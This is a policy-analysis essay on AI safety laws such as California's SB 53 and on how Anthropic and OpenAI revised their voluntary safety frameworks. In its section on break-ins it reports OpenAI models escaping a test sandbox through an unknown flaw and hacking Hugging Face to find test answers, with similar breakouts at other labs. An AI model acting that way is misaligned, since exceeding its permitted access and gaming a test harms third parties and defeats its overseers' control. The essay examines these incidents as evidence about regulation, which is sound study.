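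California's law arguably relies much more on trust than on verification. Its text doesn't let any agency test a model or demand access to one, and developers write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives. Employees who report violations provide one check, and the Attorney General can sue. Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028, but they will mostly check whether a company followed its own framework and the reporting rules, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

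The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. An investor who ignores a warning mostly loses their own money, but an AI-assisted cyberattack that takes a hospital offline can harm patients who may never have bought anything from the developer. Informing the developer's customers does little to protect those patients.

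Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an advisory group member at OpenAI. This doesn't invalidate their arguments, but the moves do show how much governments and companies draw on the same small group of experts.

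### What the laws leave uncovered

None of these laws limits how fast a company develops more capable models, although the Commission can restrict or recall a model that poses too much risk. In Gan's race model, a shared limit on capability research reduced the risk far more than required safety work did.

Models below the computing thresholds are also exempt from most duties. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models would burden fairly harmless ones. But a narrow definition misses dangerous models that take less computing power to train, and California's legislature expects that these may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Until the legislature changes them, a company with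 $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold without having to write a framework.

Developers could most easily exploit the gap in the rules on using models inside the company. The state laws cover this use through frameworks and confidential summaries, but they don't require a public report until outsiders get the model. The EU's rules may not apply to internal use at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from development as well as from use, so it is unclear how early their duties begin.

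The hacking incidents of summer 2026 show that developers may not have to report even serious events during testing. Under SB 53, a developer must report a break-in by its model to another company's systems if the harm is catastrophic, if someone is hurt after the developer loses control, or if the model deceives the developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. As Bot Mutiny describes the two cases, neither clearly meets any of these conditions, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have had no duty to tell California about them.

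## What AI developers did with safeguards they chose themselves

The frameworks that American states now make large developers follow began as company policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research centre GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Because these early frameworks were published long before the laws took effect, they show what developers do with safeguards they chose.

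### A safeguard that permits a release

Anthropic (2026) calls its original design conditional, or "if-then". A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model may have that capability, the company must add stronger safeguards and may then release the model. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment confirmed that the model needed no further safeguards.

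A better filter ties safety to capability, because it also allows the developer to release a more dangerous model. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of expected harm a year without a filter, and a filter removes 80% of that harm. If the developer releases the model as soon as the filter is finished, the expected harm over two years is 4 units. The offset rate depends on what the developer would have done without the filter.

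| Without the filter, the developer would have | Harm without the filter | Harm with the filter and the same timing | Actual harm | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released the model immediately | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Waited a year | 10 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Never released the model | 0 | 0 | 4 | Undefined |

Outsiders would see the same filter and the same release date in all three cases. The developer in the last row has exposed the public to a risk it would not otherwise have faced. That can still be ordinary risk management if the developer decided in advance how much risk was acceptable and the model's benefits justify the risk.

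Offsetting a safeguard stops being ordinary risk management if the developer raises the acceptable level of risk because a model is ready to launch. It can also increase harm by accident. If the filter stops only 40% of the harm, the immediate release causes 12 units over two years, compared with 10 from waiting a year and releasing the model with no filter. A safeguard against one danger can also allow the release of a model that has others. Anthropic's first strict deployment standard mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons, but releasing a model under it also makes the model's hacking skills available.

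A planned release can also lead a developer to build safeguards. Anthropic hoped that making safeguards a condition of releasing models would push its staff to build them faster, and it reports that this worked for the filters it uses against weapons requests.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities advanced beyond its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It grouped these procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels largely undefined.

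The company loosened some requirements in October 2024. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. If a model could copy itself and survive independently, this would now lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards. But the company also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Earlier that month, or at about the same time, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the weapons threat requires many people to get an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak (tricking the model past its safeguards) than through theft. This argument is reasonable, but changing a standard in the month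 it comes into use makes it harder to tell whether the company met the standard or adjusted it to fit the security it already had.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if risks were unacceptable | No such promise |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Future safeguards | Outlined for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
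| Security against theft by states | Company commitment for higher levels | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reports | Capability and safeguards reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Plans | Commitments tied to levels | Also a public roadmap of non-binding goals |

The rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. The company launched Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters that June, although its policy still had no threshold that required them. A developer can therefore hold back a model or add a safeguard even if its framework never mentioned doing so.

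Anthropic had made four more, smaller revisions by July. It clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews. It also stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

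The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade them, and the company found little interest in safety at the federal level.

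Finally, some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judges that protecting against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

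Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They worry that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will drop similar commitments without adopting the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that the company didn't lower any existing safeguard. They think it is better to admit that a promise won't hold than to leave it in place and use an escape clause later. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

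Anthropic weakened its promises about filters and security measures it hadn't yet built, but it kept the filters it had already used to justify a release.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this still did harm, because people had relied on the promises. Many people worried about AI saw the old policy as a compromise that let Anthropic continue building because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made none. He also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the policy was binding.

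If Mowshowitz is right, a promised safeguard can make risk-taking easier before it exists. The offset rate doesn't capture this, since there is no protection yet to offset, but the public can end up in a similar position, with extra development and less protection than it was promised. It is less clear that the promise much affected how fast Anthropic developed its models. Critics might have complained more without it, but they had no power to stop the company.

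### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

Suppose a developer would lose 12 units through delays and extra work if it declared that its model was over the line. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will show that the model was over the line, and it would then lose 40 units in reputation. The expected loss from keeping quiet is 8, so the developer doesn't declare. It would declare if lighter duties cut the loss from declaring to 5. It would also declare under the original duties if better outside scrutiny raised the chance of exposure to 40%, because the expected loss from keeping quiet would then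 be 16.

Keeping quiet in this way is avoidance rather than offsetting, because a developer that never adds the safeguard has no added protection to offset by taking more risk. The public loses all of the safeguard's expected benefit, even if the developer behaves exactly as before. When the evidence is unclear, the developer can avoid the safeguard without lying, just by resolving the doubt in its own favour.

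The history of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard offsetting is to detect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had reached it, the company would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

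The company then revised the higher threshold twice. In April it clarified that the pace of progress itself had to double, not just the productivity of researchers. Since July, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a doubling counts only if the trend also seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration. A model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

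These changes are consistent with avoidance, but also with a company trying to define something nobody has measured before. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, it added the safeguards anyway, at what it calls reasonable cost. A company has more reason to avoid a duty when it is expensive, so the biology case is weak evidence about what Anthropic would have done at the higher levels.

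Other revisions were mixed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a threshold for models that could significantly help expert teams create weapons far worse than COVID-19. In May the company raised the capability required, so that a model must now substitute for scarce experts, but lowered the required severity to weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

In August Anthropic published a document stating that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded that factor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees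 that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its share offering that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner also notes that its newest model had not met the threshold, according to the report on that model dated a day earlier. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

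By then, declaring that it had met the threshold required much less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. Meeting the threshold mainly commits the company to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, and it had already begun or finished some of this work. The declaration is what one would expect if lighter duties make companies more candid. But AI progress had also sped up, and the risk of being sued for misleading investors in a prospectus may have influenced Anthropic more than its safety policy did.

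OpenAI's experience suggests that the burden of extra safeguards doesn't always deter a company from declaring that its model has reached a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. However, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face that summer, so outsiders would probably have doubted any claim that the company's next model was below the "Critical" level.

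In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that a developer will change a threshold if a harmless model technically crosses it, and will treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. That might be sensible case by case, but it means outsiders can't use the written threshold to predict when a safeguard will appear.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers can also make the safeguards they choose depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, in different ways.

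| Framework | Starting point | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Full safeguards | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, from the second version to February 2026 | Full safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
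| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Current safeguards and modest commitments | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

Under its clause, OpenAI would lower a requirement only after confirming that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was less specific. The company warned that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

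Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them, but it now starts with less strict ones and promises to do more under certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every rival with such a model can make the same case for itself, Anthropic will match their overall protection, again with delays if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any single rival's better safeguard at a similar cost, though not necessarily to delay anything for it.

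Both kinds of promise depend heavily on the least careful company. If three rivals each have an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three meet it, triggering Anthropic's promise to match them, is only about 51%. Otherwise, at least one rival would fall short, and a clause like OpenAI's could apply if that rival released a dangerous system.

A developer that relaxes a safeguard because a rival is careless is responding to the rival, not offsetting the safeguard. But the two responses can combine. If a careful developer's faster releases lead a rival to cut its safety work, as in the race models, the careful developer could then cite the rival as a reason to weaken its own safeguard.

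### Which promises the companies kept

Anthropic has mostly kept its promises to publish and to follow set procedures. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months and published the second in August 2026, less than six months after the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the changes to its thresholds and discusses unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also finished an automated system on 6 October for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target.

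Anthropic admitted small lapses under the first version of its policy. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set wasn't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by making the policy more flexible, so some later compliance may be due to easier rules.

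A more serious failure involved a safeguard that Anthropic had promised to maintain. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from simpler chemical and biological weapons, though it still called the risk low. As with the 40% filter, a developer that overestimates a safeguard can take on more risk than it intended without relaxing its standards.

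Outside reviewers have only slightly limited Anthropic's freedom to judge itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of its reasoning.

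OpenAI's record on publishing reports is more mixed. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch. The day before publishing that plan, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. A late report prevents outsiders from objecting before people start using a model, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

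The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, while its new framework relied more on automated tests. Shorter reviews alone don't show whether this was offsetting. It could be, if the automated tests led the company to accept less certainty in return for earlier launches. It could equally be an improvement, if they find the same problems in less time.

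The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Did a chosen safeguard cause a riskier release?

To show that a safeguard led a company to release a model earlier, researchers would need to know when the company had planned to release the model without the safeguard, and that it chose an earlier date once the safeguard was ready. They would also have to rule out other reasons for the timing, such as a rival's launch. To calculate an offset rate, they would need to measure how much harm the safeguard prevents and how much the earlier release adds.

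Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 doesn't pass this test. Its policy required the safeguards to be in place before it released a model that needed them. The safeguards and the model would therefore arrive together whether Anthropic sped up the release because of the safeguards or rushed the safeguards to keep a planned release date.

Fable 5 comes closer to a clear case of offsetting, because Anthropic had publicly made wider access conditional on better safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped make the release possible, but nobody outside the company knows how long it would have held the model back without them. The release offset part of the safeguards' protection if Anthropic would otherwise have waited a year, but almost none if competition would have led it to release the model within a week anyway.

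A safeguard finished unexpectedly early or late would be more informative. If safeguards determine the pace of releases, finishing one early should bring releases forward. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding system early, in October 2026, but at the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models. This is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic turns every safety gain into an earlier launch, because the company had declared between those two events that its AI research threshold was met, and it may have been responding to a different danger.

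The pauses also suggest that companies sometimes hold back without a commitment forcing them to. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but Anthropic's pause began only a few days ago, so it can't yet meet that standard.

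AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic rewrote its policy during that year, but the faster development also shouldn't be blamed on the weaker version. AI was doing more of the company's research by then, which would have increased the pace under either version.

Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators continuing access. With regular figures, researchers could see whether the company shifts computing power towards more capable models after finishing a safeguard. They would also need its planned release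 dates, which the proposed measurements don't include.

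## What AI developers have done since the laws took effect

SB 53's main duties began on 1 January 2026, and the largest American developers already had safety frameworks by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU's code of practice. Google DeepMind's framework, the newest of the five, dates from September 2025, the month Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Each developer still had to decide which of its promises would count as legal commitments.

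Anthropic put its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. On 19 December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. It keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to detail its plans for SB 53. OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

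### Which document promises more

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wrote the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU code, and that its own practices may go further. This table compares that document with the Preparedness Framework as it stood in early 2026, before OpenAI began rewriting it.

| | Legal document | Voluntary document |
|---|---|---|
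| Models covered | Those that meet the legal definitions | Doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds |
| Highest level of hacking ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Almost the same |
| Before releasing a model that is good at hacking | OpenAI must judge the remaining risk acceptable | OpenAI must add safeguards, in some cases including ones against deception and sabotage |
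| If a rival is careless | No exception | OpenAI can lower its requirements under certain conditions |

The voluntary document is more specific on the most important points. In the legal document, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how dangerous they are but doesn't tie particular safeguards to any tier. It promises "appropriate" mitigations, uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and says it "may" consult outside experts. An outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken any of these promises.

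A developer that feared being fined for a broken promise would write this way, but there are more innocent explanations. For EU purposes, the document is only a public summary of a longer framework, so regulators may see something more precise. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own safeguards, so a developer that describes its approach in general terms may be doing all the law requires.

The legal document is stronger in other ways. It has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival lacks them. OpenAI also promises to review the document every year and to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The document covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and hasn't set detailed tiers for it.

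Anthropic's legally required compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework includes cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and now harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 of the policy has no threshold for any of these. The policy deals with the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, whereas SB 53 covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused and will address other legal requirements in separate documents.

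But Anthropic promises to publish more under the voluntary policy than SB 53 requires. Its Risk Reports must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. Under SB 53, it would only have to send the state a confidential summary.

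A safeguard that appears in a legal document may also be one the developer chose. Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years. If it would have kept a particular filter anyway, any risk it takes because of the filter isn't a response to the law.

### Did the law crowd out the pause pledge?

On 24 February 2026, 54 days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The company said it did so because of the danger of pausing while rivals went ahead and the lack of federal interest in safety. The timing alone doesn't show that a legal minimum replaced a stronger voluntary promise.

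The dates alone are weak evidence. Anthropic had revised its policy three times in the 27 months before the law took effect. At that rate, there was about an 18% chance of a revision in any 54-day period, even if the law had no effect. If the period starts when Newsom signed the law, which is just as reasonable, the chance is about 41%. Most revisions don't remove a central promise, so the chance of one that does is somewhat lower. But the trend started before California had a law. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

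KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. All four are subject to SB 53 and compete with one another, so either the law or competition could explain the retreat.

The content of the law is better evidence against crowding out. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to pause, so there was no legal minimum for Anthropic to fall back on when it dropped its pledge to pause. Fear of fines probably wasn't the reason either, because the company had already put its legal commitments in a separate document and could have left the pledge in the voluntary one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still have applied there, but making an honest pledge and later withdrawing it openly wouldn't obviously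 violate that ban.

A safety law could also crowd out voluntary pledges in a subtler way. Once a company can tell customers and employees that it complies with the law, it may have less need for a demanding pledge. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it described SB 53 as making sure that developers couldn't "quietly" abandon their transparency practices. That reassurance could make it easier to openly give up a different promise. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way, and its own explanation is plausible.

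The omission of cybersecurity from the new policy comes closer to offsetting. Anthropic's legal framework began covering cyberattacks in December. Two months later, the company removed references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy and said it would handle some legal duties elsewhere. If the first decision led to the second, the legal framework mildly crowded out a written commitment. The removal doesn't seem to have reduced protection, since Fable 5 still had cybersecurity filters.

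The Risk Reports that replaced the old commitments aren't wholly voluntary either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with SB 53 and the EU code, includes many of the same elements.

| | What the law or EU code already demands | What Anthropic adds by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | A full reassessment of the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | A public report every three to six months |
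| Models used internally | Regular summaries to California, which are confidential | Public discussion of some models |
| Justification | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether benefits to the world justify the risk |
| Outside review | Depends on the model and the law | Published review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |

Anthropic would have had to do much of the work behind the report anyway, so counting the whole report as a new voluntary measure would overstate how much the company gave in exchange for its old pledge. The report mostly adds public disclosure, which is still valuable because rivals and researchers can read it.

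A fairer test of crowding out would use SB 53's revenue threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue rises past $500 million takes on the law's main duties the next year, although its technology and rivals may have changed little. If several such companies weakened their voluntary promises just after passing the threshold, and similar companies below it didn't, the law would be a likely cause.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

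The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to add safeguards before releasing such a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added some, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

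The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards in the framework, meant to protect against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken a promise that SB 53 made binding.

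OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that neither its tests nor its safety advisers had found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

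The critics had two good objections. The first is that OpenAI resolved uncertainty in its own favour, since it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. But a company that really means two conditions to apply together shouldn't have to add expensive safeguards because it phrased the rule badly.

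California's Attorney General hasn't publicly settled the question. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Evidence from inside companies may also be harder to get than the law's supporters hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects as whistleblowers.

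If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the rule by leaving out a safeguard it had promised, but that isn't offsetting. If OpenAI is right, it complied with the law. Either way, OpenAI may have offset the safeguards it did add, but as with Fable 5, nobody outside the company knows when it would have released the model without them.

OpenAI's later actions may matter more. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the legally binding document, and OpenAI defended itself by arguing about what the framework meant. Three months later, OpenAI designated a new, vaguer document as its framework under SB 53. If the Preparedness Framework had been binding until then, SB 53 no longer required OpenAI to keep the more specific promises in it. The change would then have crowded out a legal commitment rather than a safeguard, since OpenAI said it would continue to follow both documents.

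OpenAI had other reasons to write the new document. It also serves as the public summary for the EU code, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the AI Act in August. Anthropic had separated its two documents before anyone accused it of a breach. The dispute may not have affected the timing, but it did show OpenAI's lawyers the risk of using a voluntary policy as a legal one too.

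### Break-ins that the law didn't cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off so the test would measure their full ability. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

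The law didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, as Pho (2026) also notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, so the low legal minimum didn't stop these companies from disclosing more than it required. But OpenAI had less choice than it seems, because Hugging Face had already announced that it had been hacked and might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. KQED also points out that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them.

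Officials responded through channels other than SB 53. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, criticising the company for failing to confirm that its testing environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The European Commission then sent formal requests for information.

The OpenAI incident shows that the law, which focuses on releases, had a gap around internal testing. It does not show displacement, in which the law leads developers to take their risks in internal testing instead. OpenAI had its own reasons to test whether its models could hack, since its voluntary framework depends on such tests.

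The duty to evaluate models complicates the earlier distinction between disclosure duties and safeguard duties. An evaluation can create danger if the developer has to turn off the model's filters to get an accurate result. The extra risk then comes from carrying out the duty itself, so a developer that tested more often to satisfy a regulator would also need better containment.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

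On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

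These would be expensive safeguard duties. OpenAI said its own new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had also paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger controls were ready.

The single-actor model treated willing and unwilling actors as fixed types, but OpenAI's request suggests that a developer can change from one to the other. Suppose an embarrassing incident makes actor B count a loss of 3 per unit of activity instead of 1. B now gains 11.6 from the original safeguard, more than its installation cost of 10, so B adopts it without being forced. B's offset rate rises from 6% to 21% because it now has more caution to give up. But the harm with the safeguard in place is 17, compared with 19 when a law forced the less worried B to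 install it.

A researcher who classified OpenAI as unwilling because it opposed SB 53 in 2025 could therefore misread its behaviour a year later. If OpenAI took more risk after adding the new controls, the researcher might treat this as evidence of how developers respond to required measures, even though OpenAI added the controls before any law required them.

The request may have had a competitive motive. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could act as a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often can't. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most duties, so this effect would mainly matter if California extended the rules to them. But large rivals that hadn't yet built similar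 controls would face new costs immediately.

Kimura thinks the rules could both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary. In the race models, a developer that has already adopted a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to adopt it too, because otherwise it alone is delayed. A rule requiring a safeguard OpenAI already has wouldn't directly change OpenAI's behaviour, but it could make the company less afraid of being overtaken. OpenAI might then slow down further or continue as before.

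### The models Anthropic had to withdraw

State laws mostly required developers to produce documentation. The clearest case of a government forcing a developer to change its conduct was federal. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

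Anthropic withdrew the models from more people than the order covered because complying narrowly was harder than complying broadly. This is the reverse of displacement. Anthropic also could not offset the restriction by using the models more widely.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that this happened after Anthropic added more safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the safeguards as a response to the government's concerns.

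Anthropic added filters by choice before it launched Fable 5 in June, and it added more under government pressure before relaunching it in July. This is unusually close to the ideal comparison, in which the same developer takes the same kind of measure once by choice and once because it has to.

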